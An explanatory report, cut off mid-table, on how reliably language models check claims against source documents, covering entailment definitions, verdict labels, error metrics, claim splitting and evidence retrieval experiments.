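# How Reliably Language Models Check Claims Against Source Documents

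## What checking a claim against a source means

Checking a claim against a source means deciding whether a particular text supports a particular statement. Editors, lawyers and scientific reviewers have long done this. Language models now do it too, very often on text that another language model wrote.

In an example from *MiniCheck* (2024), a paper about a small checking model, the source is an interview about airlines. One speaker, Lin, says that some airlines will call weather and labour problems out of their control. Another, Trippler, first answers that "those" are in the airlines' control, then concedes the point about weather but not labour: "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." The claim to be checked, a one-sentence summary of the interview, is that some airlines call weather and labour problems beyond their control and that experts disagree.

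The summary reads well and most of it is right. But it packs four facts into one sentence: airlines disclaim the weather, airlines disclaim labour problems, experts disagree about the weather, and experts disagree about labour. Trippler concedes the weather, so the third fact has no support and the whole sentence fails with it. A checker that stopped at Trippler's first sentence would have passed it. (A stricter reader might also stop at the plural "experts", since in the quoted lines only Trippler objects.)

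A *claim* is a statement that we can test against a source. The summary sentence is a claim, and so is each of its four facts. The interview is the *source document*. The model that produced the summary is the *writer model*, and the model or program that decides whether the source supports a claim is the *checker*.

### When a source supports a claim

A source is usually said to *entail* a claim if a reader who accepts the source would also accept the claim. Logicians use the word more strictly. They say a text entails a statement only if the text could not possibly be true while the statement is false, and many ordinary inferences from a news story fail that standard. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini chose a more practical definition for a contest between entailment-recognising programs, which they describe in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing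 Textual Entailment* (2005). Under their rule, a text entails a hypothesis if people would typically infer the hypothesis from it, given common background knowledge. Every part of the hypothesis has to follow, but a very probable inference is enough. For example, one of their texts mentions a shootout in May 1993 that killed a cardinal. The organisers marked the hypothesis that he died in 1993 as true, although he could in theory have been wounded in the shootout and died in 1994.

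*Defining Textual Entailment*, by Korman, Mack and colleagues, gives counterexamples to each of the logical definitions. Under strict implication, a self-contradictory text entails every statement. Strict implication also denies that "There are Algerians in Paris" entails "There are Algerians in France", because Paris could come to belong to another country. The paper also criticizes the practical definition, which *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* words as what a human reader would typically infer to be "most likely true". Someone who reads that lions are dangerous can infer that they are reading something, but the sentence about lions doesn't support that conclusion. Under the paper's replacement definition, a text entails a hypothesis if a typical reader would be *justified in inferring* what the hypothesis expresses from what the text expresses. A careless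 inference therefore doesn't count merely because many readers would make it. The paper also shows that this kind of entailment is nonmonotonic, which means that extra text can undo it. In the airline interview, Trippler's first sentence supports the summary and the next one removes that support.

The standard definition for text written by a model comes from *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021). A statement s is *attributable to identified sources* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the set of passages the system supplied with the statement. The paper's running example is a paragraph that gives George Harrison's date of birth, 25 February 1943, and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968. The statement that Harrison was 25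 when the album came out is attributable to this paragraph, even though the paragraph never gives his age, because the hearer can calculate it from the two dates.

The definition applies only to statements that can be understood on their own. "He was 25 years old" cannot be checked without knowing who "he" is and what time the sentence refers to. Rashkin and colleagues therefore asked human raters to judge whether they could understand the model's output before showing them the source. The raters then judged whether the source supported *all* of the output. Hiding the source at first was crucial, because raters who can see it tend to fill in the gaps in a vague sentence themselves. Misleading wording, missing context and small changes of detail all counted as failures.

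These standards do not quite agree. If the source has "most of the passengers survived" and the claim is that some passengers died, Korman and colleagues count the claim as entailed, because a writer who knew that everyone had survived would not have written "most". Rashkin and colleagues told their raters to assume nothing beyond what the text conveys, and a rater following that instruction could well decide that the claim is unsupported. The annotation rules in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) require that the evidence "states or clearly implies" every part of a claim, including names, dates, numbers and places, but raters can still disagree about what a source clearly implies.

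Background knowledge causes similar trouble. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes a test item whose verdict depends on knowing that the Red Devils are Manchester United. The model treated the two names as the same team and accepted the claim. A human rater who did not know the nickname might reject it, and both verdicts would be reasonable. None of the definitions above really settles such cases. Some apparent checker errors are probably disagreements about how much background knowledge a reader may use.

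### The verdicts

For *FEVER*, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) made 185,445 claims by altering sentences from Wikipedia and sorted them under three labels that have remained in use. A claim is labeled *supported* if the source establishes it, *contradicted* (originally "refuted") if the source conflicts with it, and *not enough information* if the source does neither.

A claim with several parts needs a rule for combining the verdicts on each part. *DecomposeRL* (2026), a method that checks a claim by breaking it into smaller questions, counts the claim as supported only if the answers confirm every part, and as refuted if they contradict any part. Otherwise, the label is "not enough information". The instructions to the judge model in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) follow the same rule and add a fourth label, "conflicting". Under these instructions,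 a mismatch between a claim about this year and a source that has only last year's figure does not count as a contradiction, and the claim may remain open.

Many tests use only two verdicts. *MiniCheck* counts contradicted claims as "unsupported" because contradictions are rare in its test data. Seo and colleagues also merge the two categories when they compute scores, as do Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) in *ContextCheck*, although their checker starts with three labels. Merging them matters little for a pass-or-fail decision, but quite a lot to someone who has to correct the text. In an example from *SEVA* (2026), another checking system, the claim says 500 participants from 12 countries, while the source says 500 volunteers from 8 nations. *SEVA* labels the claim "Not Attributable", the same label it would get if the source didn't mention countries. An editor could fix the first error by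 changing 12 to 8, but would need another source for a missing fact.

### Faithful is not the same as true

Checkers of the kind described here test *faithfulness*, which is agreement with the source, rather than *factuality*, which is agreement with the world. The two can differ because a source may support a false claim or fail to support a true one.

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence summaries of BBC articles. One article is about the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. Both the journalist's own summary and a model's summary correctly date the election to 2016, but the article doesn't give the date. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, describe a similar case in which the article mentions only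 "Mr Juncker" and the summary calls him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. Judged strictly against the articles, both additions are unsupported.

Additions that a source does not support can still be true, so "unsupported" should not be treated as meaning "false". Maynez and colleagues found that over 90% of the material their models had added from outside the article was wrong. Cao and colleagues looked at 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in summaries by a different model. Of the items that the source did not support, 441 were true and 421 were false or impossible to confirm. The two groups counted different units and tested different models, so their results do not contradict each other. Both groups think that true additions can improve a summary, and they may be right about summaries, but a checker still has to reject such additions if its task is to establish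 what the source supports.

The opposite case, a claim that is faithful to its source but false, is easy to produce on purpose. The BBC reporter Thomas Germain put up a web page that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not, according to his account in Namibian Sun's *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI and it only took 20 minutes*. A checker given Germain's page as the source and his ranking as the claim should return "supported". The error is in the choice of source, and even a careful comparison of the claim with the page would not reveal it.

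### The task in symbols, and its four steps

*MiniCheck* writes the checker as a function M(D, c), where D is a document and c a claim. The function returns 1 if D supports c and 0 if it does not. (Inside, the model usually produces a score, and a cut-off such as 0.5 turns the score into a verdict.) With several documents D₁, D₂, … the verdict is the largest of the individual results:

verdict(c) = max over j of M(Dⱼ, c)

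In words, the claim passes if at least one document supports it.

This setup assumes that each claim makes sense on its own and that a single document is enough to settle it. If half the evidence is in one document and half in another, both checks return 0 and a sound claim fails, unless someone joins the two texts first. Taking the maximum also hides disagreement, because one supporting document outweighs any number that contradict the claim. A "conflicting" label is useful in such cases. In this notation, a verdict applies to a claim and a document together, so the same claim can get different verdicts from different sources. The human raters in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* judged each claim twice, once against evidence from the web and once against evidence from Wikipedia, so a claim could pass one check and fail the other.

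Judging a claim against a source is one of four steps in a full check. A person or program must first *split* the text into claims and *find* the passages relevant to each. The checker then *judges* each claim against its passages, and a last step *combines* the results into a verdict on the sentence or a score for the whole text. *MiniCheck* cites biographies of 110 to 150 words that contain 26 to 41 facts each. Checking every fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 judgements per biography.

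Developers run such checks on summaries, where the source is the article being summarized, and on answers that come with citations. For cited answers, *CryptoAnalystBench* (2026) describes attribution as whether the cited evidence supports every claim in the response. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026) check the long reports that AI research tools write from web searches, and they separate relevance from support. In their example, a report calls the Taylor series a *finite* sum of terms and cites an online calculus textbook. The citation is relevant because the textbook covers Taylor series, but it does not support the claim because the textbook defines them as infinite sums. Checkers' verdicts also go into factuality rankings and, as Seo and colleagues note, serve as a reward signal when developers train models to be more factual.

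### Counting the errors

A checker makes a *false acceptance* when it passes a claim that the source does not support, and a *false alarm* when it rejects a claim that the source does support. This report avoids the term "false positive" because papers use it for opposite errors. Leung and colleagues use it for a bad citation that the judge accepted. *MiniCheck* argues that the false positive rate should be low because most generated statements are correct, which makes sense only if a positive result is a flagged error.

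Take an invented test of 1,000 claims, of which the source supports 900.

| | Checker passes | Checker rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source supports the claim | 855 | 45 (false alarms) | 900 |
| Source does not support it | 40 (false acceptances) | 60 | 100 |

The checker is right 915 times, an accuracy of 91.5%, but a program that passed everything would score 90%. Real test sets can be just as lopsided. RAGTruth, as listed by Yin and colleagues, has 16,113 supported sentences and 1,535 unsupported ones, so passing every sentence would score about 91%. Researchers therefore prefer measures other than accuracy.

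*Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Here that is (855/900 + 60/100) / 2 = (0.95 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.775. A checker that passes every claim scores 0.5, the same as a coin toss.

*Macro F1* is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each verdict. A verdict's F1 score is the harmonic mean of its precision (the share of claims given that verdict for which it was correct) and its recall (the share of claims for which that verdict was correct that received it). For "supported", precision is 855/895 and recall is 855/900, so F1 is 0.953. For "unsupported", precision is 60/105 and recall is 60/100, so F1 is 0.585. Macro F1 is therefore 0.769. The precision of 60/105 means that 43% of this checker's rejections are false alarms, even though it rejects only 5% of the supported claims. When most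 claims are supported, even a low false-alarm rate can make a large share of the rejections wrong.

*Cohen's kappa* measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement between checker and reference labels, and pₑ is the agreement to expect if each handed out its verdicts at random in the same proportions as before. In the table pₒ is 0.915. The labels pass 90% of claims and the checker passes 89.5%, so pₑ = 0.9 × 0.895 + 0.1 × 0.105 = 0.816, and κ = 0.099 / 0.184, or about 0.54. Blanket approval scores 0. Researchers use kappa for pairs of human raters too, and a relative of it, Fleiss's kappa, for larger groups. The annotators of FEVER reached 0.68 on that measure, a reminder that the reference labels are themselves judgements on which people differ.

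None of these single figures shows whether a checker is too strict or too lenient. Leung and colleagues found that judges with similar F1 scores differed substantially in leniency, so they also report *pass-rate drift*, the checker's pass rate minus the true one. Drift can be small even when a checker makes many errors, because false alarms and false acceptances offset each other. The checker in the table passes 89.5% of claims when the true rate is 90%, a drift of only half a percentage point towards strictness, yet it raises 45 false alarms and accepts 40 of the 100 unsupported claims.

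## Splitting a text into claims that can be checked

Most sentences make more than one claim, so a full check usually starts with *decomposition*, in which a model rewrites a sentence as a list of short statements with one fact in each. A companion step, *decontextualization*, replaces pronouns and restores missing context so that each statement makes sense alone.

Take an invented sentence about an invented sleeping pill, Zelorin: "Its maker tested it on 60 adults and reports that it may reduce anxiety in the short term." The sentence before it names the maker, Harrow. Decontextualization turns the pronouns into names: "Harrow tested Zelorin on 60 adults and reports that Zelorin may reduce anxiety in the short term." Decomposition then gives two claims:

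- Harrow tested Zelorin on 60 adults.
- Harrow reports that Zelorin may reduce anxiety in the short term.

A poor splitter might output "Zelorin reduces anxiety" instead, which drops "may", "in the short term" and the fact that this is the maker's own report. If the source is Harrow's cautious account of a four-week trial, the checker will correctly reject the shortened claim, and the writer model will be marked wrong for something it never wrote. Splitting can also hide an error. If the writer model had written "may reduce anxiety for years", a splitter that cut "for years" would leave a claim that the source supports. The checker would correctly accept it, and the overstatement would go undetected.

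The splitting prompt in *MaxIM* (2026), a paper on summarization, tells the model to write one fact per sentence, replace pronouns with nouns and omit no factual information. It doesn't mention hedges, so it is unclear whether a word like "may" counts as factual information. A prompt can also include a bad split as an example. The prompt in *CLATTER* (2025), a method for detecting unsupported statements, splits "A blue motorcycle parked by paint chipped doors" into facts that include "the doors are paint". *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) sorts splitting errors into four types: omitted context, ambiguity, needless fragmentation and altered meaning.

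### How finely to split

Much of the later work builds on *FActScore* (2023), which breaks a text into *atomic facts*, short statements with one piece of information each, and scores it by the share that a source supports:

score = supported facts / all facts

A biography with 30 facts, 24 of them supported, scores 0.8. The score ignores what the text leaves out, so a model can raise it by writing less. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of *FActScore*, lists three assumptions behind the score: whether the source supports a fact is never debatable, every fact matters equally, and the source doesn't contradict itself. Fine splitting also requires many checks. The short *FActScore* biographies mentioned earlier have 26 to 41 facts and need as many as 205 checks each.

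Splitting a sentence into smaller claims has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, break a sentence about plastic bag bans in California and New York down to "California exists". But people and models often agree on a reasonable level of detail. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced the same number of claims for 211 of 277 sentences, while ChatGPT produced more for 48 and fewer for 18. The disagreements matter because the number of facts is the denominator of the score, so the same biography can score differently depending on how it is split.

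*TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) aims to check the small parts of a claim without losing their context. Its example is "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million, excluding overseas departments." If a splitter keeps this as one claim, a wrong year makes the whole claim wrong. If it produces only "France has a population of 64.5 million", the checker has no date to compare. *TriQua* keeps the population as a core statement and attaches the date and the exclusion as labelled qualifiers. The checker gets all three parts together but can mark only the date as wrong, in which case the claim scores two out of three. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, the scores differed from human scores by 0.082 on average, compared with 0.085 and 0.090 for two earlier methods. That gain is small, and a better reason for an editor to use the method is probably that it shows which part of a claim is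 wrong.

### Adding enough context, but not too much

Replacing "she" with a name may not be enough to identify the person. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a claim that Ann Jansson, a Swedish footballer, won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. If the claim is shortened to "Ann Jansson won a medal", a page about another Ann Jansson could support it. Too much detail causes the opposite problem. If the claim also gives her date of birth and her club, a document that confirms the medal but not the date of birth does not support the whole claim.

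They define a *molecular fact* as a claim with just enough context to identify who and what it is about. If several wordings do this, they prefer the one that the most documents would support. For example, they would describe Jason Martin as a "rugby player" rather than name a club he used to play for.

The test used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on a document about the right person. Accuracy was 68.7% for bare atomic facts and 73.4% to 76.2% for three ways of adding context. One of these, the molecular method, reached 74.7%, slightly below a simple instruction to add context. But in a hand check of 25 claims, the molecular method added too much context to 24% of them, compared with 56% for the simple instruction. All the methods did poorly on unsupported claims, where accuracy rose from 22.4%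 to 38.8% at best. In a separate experiment, between 1.7% and 9.6% of claims, depending on the method, received excess context that could turn a correct "supported" into a rejection.

Metropolitansky and Larson doubt that people can tell whether a claim has enough context just by reading it. In one of their examples, John Smith goes on a podcast about electric vehicles and argues for government regulation. A splitter turns this into the claim "John Smith supports government regulations", which seems complete on its own. But a checker might reject the claim after finding that he opposes regulation of healthcare, even though the original sentence was right.

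They propose comparing verdicts instead. A model writes a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, searches for evidence for both versions, and checks whether the verdict changes. With Google Search, the verdict changed for 11.5% of the claims from their own splitter, Claimify. For another 7.9%, both versions were judged supported, but the evidence for the short one did not support the full one. This could happen with "Miller has been described as an architect", taken from a sentence about the architect of Trump's immigration policies, if the search finds a different Miller who designs buildings. Three other splitters did only slightly worse. Some verdicts may have changed because the search results differed, so these figures are best read as rough upper estimates of the harm from missing context.

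### Statements that cannot be checked

Some statements are too ambiguous to check on their own. Seo and colleagues give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", in which "this" could refer to anything. While assembling their ClearFacts test set, they showed a model each statement without its source and removed those it labeled ambiguous or unverifiable, about 42% of the examples. That figure is based on one model's labels for isolated sentences, and many of the removed statements would probably become checkable if the previous sentence were restored. For the overpopulation example, a checker would still need to know who holds that view.

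Claimify deals with such statements before it splits anything. A model first discards sentences with no verifiable content and removes opinion from mixed ones. For example, it cuts "iconic" from a sentence about the American flag but keeps the mention of its 50 stars. It then looks for ambiguity. "They will update the policy next year" is ambiguous unless the context identifies the group, the policy and the year. If readers with the context would probably disagree about the meaning, Claimify drops the whole sentence, including any clear parts. Finally, it writes the claims, with square brackets around anything it inferred from context.

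Metropolitansky and Larson ran four splitters with GPT-4o on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot and compared the results. Human annotators had found a factual claim in only 63% of the sentences in those answers.

| Splitter | Claims that follow from the text | Checkable details captured | Sentences without a factual claim left alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 97.9% |
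| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 6.5% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 2.7% |

About one in nine of DnD's claims did not follow from the text. VeriScore's claims rarely misstated the text, but they left out 44% of the checkable details, so any errors in those details would go unchecked. SAFE and DnD extracted "claims" from almost every sentence, partly because their prompts have no instructions for sentences that contain no claims. Claimify's own developers ran this comparison and relied heavily on a model to grade the results, although they agreed with most of its judgements when they checked samples by hand.

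### How errors add up

Under the usual rule that every part of a sentence must pass, small error rates grow. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of supported facts and its errors are independent. A fully supported sentence with n facts then passes with probability

(1 − 0.05)ⁿ

For four facts this is 0.95⁴, or about 81%, so the checker wrongly rejects nearly one sound sentence in five. If the same rule applied to whole biographies, a biography with 26 supported facts would pass 26% of the time, and one with 41 would pass 12% of the time. To pass 95% of sound four-fact sentences, the checker could wrongly reject only about 1.3% of supported facts.

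In practice, errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If one misreading of the source makes the checker reject all four facts together, the pass rate stays closer to 95%. Checking the whole sentence at once also produces false alarms, and splitting produces fewer if the whole-sentence false-alarm rate is above 19%.

Hu and colleagues soften the rule by taking the harmonic mean of the checker's scores and passing a text if the result is above 0.5. This protects against a single mistaken score, but it can also pass a text when the checker correctly gives one fact a low score. For example, a text whose facts score 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.3 passes with a harmonic mean of 0.62.

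### Does splitting improve the verdict?

*MiniCheck* tested splitting claims while keeping the documents the same. Average balanced accuracy rose from 75.3% to 75.6% for GPT-4 and fell from 74.7% to 73.3% for the paper's own best model. Five of the six other checkers changed by less than two points, and one lost 3.3. Most claims contained two to four facts, and splitting them raised the cost of running GPT-4 on the 13,000 test items from $107 to $212. Decontextualization made no difference to GPT-4 either. This is compatible with the Ann Jansson results, because each claim in *MiniCheck* already came with its documents, so there was little risk of retrieving one about the wrong person. According to the paper, both steps should still help with finding documents.

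Other experiments had found gains from splitting, and Hu and colleagues tried to explain the conflict. On single sentences from Wikipedia, *FActScore*'s splitting method raised the balanced accuracy of a weak checker, AlignScore, from 54.8% to 56.9%, but lowered a larger MiniCheck model's from 80.0% to 71.1%. On longer ChatGPT answers, the same MiniCheck model gained about two points from VeriScore's coarser splits. GPT-4o-mini also gained two points with VeriScore but lost more than seven with *FActScore*'s method. The effect of splitting therefore depended on the splitting method as well as the strength of the checker and the length of the text.

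They describe the trade-off with a formula:

gain = A(k_d)(1 − E) − A(k_o)(1 − e)

Here A(k) is the checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, k_o is the complexity of the original, and k_d is the complexity of the pieces. The error from one search is e, while E combines the errors from splitting and from all the extra searches. If e were 5% and E were 10% (invented numbers), a weak checker whose accuracy rises from 60% on whole texts to 75% on pieces would gain about 10 points overall, while a strong one that goes from 88% to 92% would lose nearly a point. Hu and colleagues did not measure e and E separately, so the formula explains their results but cannot yet predict when to split. They did find a rough limit in a test on 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences, where the best number of pieces never exceeded the number of sentences.

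The pattern also holds for newer models. Liu and colleagues gave five recent open models the claims in ClearFacts and their evidence. On all five, checking the whole claim scored higher overall than any splitting method, beating the best one by 0.3 to 4.1 points of macro F1. On the model with the widest gap, splitting with *TriQua* lowered the share of supported claims that passed from 80.8% to 73.4% and barely changed the share of unsupported claims rejected. We would expect this if false alarms add up across facts.

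But wrong labels may partly explain these scores. Liu and colleagues examined 50 claims that *TriQua* had rejected although they were labelled "supported" and had passed the whole-claim check. *TriQua* was too strict in 20 of them, and the split itself was at fault in only 4. In 23, the claim did contain an overstatement or another flaw that the whole-claim check had missed. So splitting probably catches more errors than the scores show, though this sample leaves out any errors that the whole-claim check found and *TriQua* missed.

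Splitting claims has better support when it improves the evidence used to check them. *QuanTemp* (2024) found that breaking claims about numbers into questions improved verdicts, especially for partly correct claims, and attributes this to better searches. For *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues had annotators mark the relevant passages for each part of 399 complicated rumours from Twitter. Splitting helped when each part came with its own passage, but not when the prompt repeated all the evidence after every part, which is closer to how many systems work. In their best-case setup, the model also received the correct verdict on each part, so the gain is likely to be smaller in an ordinary system.

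Leaving claims whole is also risky, because models tend to accept a multi-part statement when the evidence covers only some of it, as *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) found that *FActScore*'s level of detail does not suit every checker, so it trains a small model to decide how far to split claims for a given checker. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead uses the parts to organise the search, then scores the retrieved passages against the full claim. For the Zelorin claim, a system could look up the trial and the anxiety result separately, then judge the evidence against the original sentence, including "may" and "in the short term".

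## Finding the relevant passage and judging whether it is enough

A checker can read all of a short news article. With a long contract or a collection of web pages, a program usually has to pick out a few passages first, and the checker sees only those. Mistakes at this stage are hard to fix later, because even a careful reading of the wrong passages cannot settle the claim.

### How a search picks the passages

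The simplest method is *keyword search*, which scores each passage by the words it shares with the claim. A standard formula, BM25, gives a passage points for each word of the claim and adds them up:

points = IDF × f(k₁ + 1) / (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here IDF is a weight that is higher for rarer words, f is the number of times the word occurs in the passage, and L is the passage's length divided by the average length. With the typical constants k₁ = 1.5 and b = 0.75, a word that occurs once in a passage of average length adds exactly its IDF to the score, while a word that occurs five times adds only 1.92 times its IDF. The same matches add less to the score of a longer passage.

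Keyword search fails when the claim and the source use different words. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drug "inhibits" tumour growth, where the research abstract uses "suppresses". The search missed the deciding sentence, and the model answered "not enough information" to a supported claim.

*Embedding search* is meant to get around this. A model turns the claim and every passage into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and the program returns the passages whose lists are closest to the claim's. This works better than keyword search on some datasets but not others. On SciFact, a set of biomedical claims, Usmanova and colleagues found that an embedding-based system had 73% of the relevant documents in its top five results, against 22% for a plain keyword method.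 On AVeriTeC, a set of real-world claims with evidence from the web, the keyword method had 13% and the embedding-based system 7%.

*Hybrid search* runs both methods and merges the rankings. A common rule gives a passage 1/(60 + r) points from each list, where r is its rank in that list. A passage that comes third in both lists gets 2/63, or 0.0317, and ranks just above one that comes first in one list and tenth in the other (0.0307). A *reranker*, a second model that reads the claim together with each candidate passage, can then improve the order of the merged list, but it is too slow to run on a whole collection.

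The last step limits how much text the checker reads. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, let each search return up to 40 candidates but gave the checker at most eight passages and 16,000 characters. When the limit is fixed, more searching can do harm because a newly found passage may replace one the checker needed.

### What counts as enough

A relevant passage may not settle the claim. Pavlíček and colleagues illustrate this with an invented claim, "The founder of Acme was born in France", and three passages: Mira founded Acme, Mira was born in Alder, and Alder is a city in France. Only the three together support the claim. A search for the claim's words could easily miss the passage about Alder, which shares only "France" with the claim.

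To measure whether a search has found enough, they rely on human annotators, who recorded one or more sets of sentences that settle each claim. The evidence is complete if the checker receives every sentence of at least one set:

complete = 1 if A ⊆ P for some annotated set A, and 0 otherwise

where P is the set of annotated sentences that reached the checker. This is only a stand-in for sufficiency. Other sentences might settle the claim just as well, and the annotators might have been wrong about theirs.

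Incomplete evidence can look complete. In another of Usmanova and colleagues' examples, the claim is that a vaccine candidate cut symptomatic COVID-19 by 90%. The search returned a snippet about a different arm of the trial, where the figure was 70%, and the model answered "refuted". Given both figures, it might have answered that the claim was right about one arm.

Models have also been too willing to answer from poor search results. Yao, Sun and Xue (2025), in *Fact-checking AI-generated news reports*, gave GPT-4 claims from invented news stories, with and without results from a Google search. With search results, the model declined to assess far fewer claims, but it made more wrong assessments as well as more correct ones. It tended to give a verdict even when the search found nothing. GPT-4 is now an old model, and more recent ones are often too reluctant to answer.

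### Errors that remain after the evidence is found

Pavlíček and colleagues wanted to know how many errors come from the search and how many come later. They took 293 claims: 100 from FEVER, 93 from its adversarially written successor FEVER 2.0, and 100 from AVeriTeC. Qwen 3.5, an open model with 9 billion parameters, judged all of them. In the first part of the experiment, they deliberately made the evidence easy to find. FEVER and FEVER 2.0, which use Wikipedia, each had a store of about 50 annotated passages, and each AVeriTeC claim had its own store of one to ten question-and-answer pairs written by the annotators.

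One hybrid search retrieved complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet the system got 78 of the 293 claims wrong, and in 56 of those cases the model had been given the complete evidence.

This can happen with the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity.

1. The search returned the annotated sentence, which says that the holiday honours exactly those contributions.
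2. The model read it correctly. Its written reasoning concluded that the sentence refutes the claim, and it marked the passage as refuting.
3. In the field for the final verdict, however, the model wrote "supported".
4. A program then checked the reply against a rule that a "supported" verdict needs at least one passage marked as supporting. It found none and changed the verdict to "not enough information".

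The search and reading steps both worked, but the final answer was wrong. The rule correctly detected the contradiction, but all it could do was make the program abstain. If the program had taken the verdict from the passage markings instead, it would have been correct in this case and the four others like it.

The final label was "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had marked as supported or refuted. The model had complete evidence for 33 of them. It abstained on 15 of those 33. It gave a verdict on each of the other 18, but a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". Ten of those 18 verdicts had been correct.

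One rule caused most of the damage. It sends claims that report someone's statement to a second check of who said what and when. The program recognised such claims by words like "said" and "declared", so it also reviewed a claim about the first coronavirus case "declared" in Milwaukee County and a claim that 35% of revenue "goes to states", where it misread "states" as a verb. The review withheld ten verdicts, seven of them correct. On AVeriTeC, the rules together cut the number of correct verdicts from 71 to 65, one fewer than a program would get by answering "refuted" every time.

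The rules also led the program to throw out two correct verdicts where the evidence was spread over two passages. In both cases, the passages together supported the claim and the model passed it, but the model had marked each passage as only partial support, so neither met the rule's threshold.

The model's own abstentions are harder to call errors. For example, it abstained when a passage described a film as science fiction and the claim called it a horror film. The annotators judged that the passage refuted the claim, but a film can be both, and I expect many careful readers would agree with the model.

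The researchers tried four procedures that let the model ask follow-up questions or choose its own searches. These used roughly two to nine times as many model calls as the basic system but brought no consistent gain, which is unsurprising when the first search has already found nearly everything. Small differences would have been hard to detect anyway, because the model changed its verdict on 20 of the 293 claims when the researchers ran the basic system twice with identical requests.

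They also gave ten models from eight families the same fixed passages. Accuracy ranged from 72% to 85% on FEVER, 60% to 80% on FEVER 2.0 and 48% to 72% on AVeriTeC, and no model was the most accurate on all three. Of 215 supported or refuted claims, the models each labeled between 17 and 82 as "not enough information". The 9-billion-parameter Qwen model mislabeled the fewest claims this way, fewer than the Qwen models with 27 and 122 billion parameters.

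Across the ten models, the rules removed 57 correct verdicts and turned 22 wrong ones into correct abstentions. Eight of the models sometimes gave a verdict that contradicted their own reading of the passages, so errors like the Labor Day one are not limited to one small model. But the models' own abstentions outnumbered those imposed by the rules by 391 to 85, partly because this test left out the harmful rule about reported statements. The researchers did not check whether these passages contained complete evidence, so some of the abstentions may have been justified.

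### When the evidence is hard to find

In the second part of the experiment, Pavlíček and colleagues replaced the small stores with full collections of 20.8 million passages for the Wikipedia claims and 72,768 archived web documents for AVeriTeC. They kept the claims, the model and the reading budget the same.

| Single hybrid search | FEVER | FEVER 2.0 | AVeriTeC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, small stores | 81.0% | 74.2% | 65.0% |
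| Accuracy, full collections | 62.0% | 57.0% | 36.0% |
| Complete evidence in view, small stores | 65 of 66 | 62 of 62 | 99 of 100 |
| Complete evidence in view, full collections | 54 of 66 | 55 of 62 | 6 of 99 |

Accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points. On Wikipedia, missing evidence doesn't explain the drop, because the system was right almost as often as before on claims with annotated evidence (56 against 57 on FEVER, and 45 against 44 on FEVER 2.0). Nearly all the loss was on claims labelled "not enough information", where correct answers dropped from 49 of 65 to 14. In the small stores, 39 of these 65 claims had no passage on their subject, so abstaining was easy. The full Wikipedia has pages on those subjects, and the model usually found something in them that seemed to support or refute the claim. Nobody checked whether the model had read too much into related passages or the annotators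 had missed real evidence.

AVeriTeC differs because the form of the evidence changed too. In the small stores, the model read the annotators' answers, which can come close to stating the verdict, but in the full collections it had to find the facts in ordinary web pages. At least one cited page was missing from the collection for 60 of the 99 claims. Even on the 39 claims with no missing pages, though, correct verdicts fell from 26 to 13. The last figure in the table counts cited pages rather than answers, so it is not directly comparable with the 99 above it.

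Extra searching still did not recover the loss. A version that chose its own searches made 8 to 11 model calls per claim and reached 42% on AVeriTeC, six points more than the single search, but with so few claims the difference could be due to chance. On 714 further Wikipedia claims, it scored 1.5 points lower. These results all come from one small model, and a larger one might well search better. The researchers had also used the 293 claims while developing the system.

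Usmanova and colleagues attributed more of the errors to retrieval. They tested systems on four sets of claims, then replaced the retrieved evidence with passages that human annotators had picked. For the two Llama 3.1 models in this comparison, accuracy rose by 14 to 22 points on every set. They also tested a much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, on small samples from AVeriTeC and from ClimateCheck, which pairs social-media posts about the climate with scientific abstracts.

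| Evidence given to Claude Opus 4.8 | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 69.1% |
| One keyword search | 38.1% | 60.0% |
| Up to two rounds of search | 47.6% | 56.4% |
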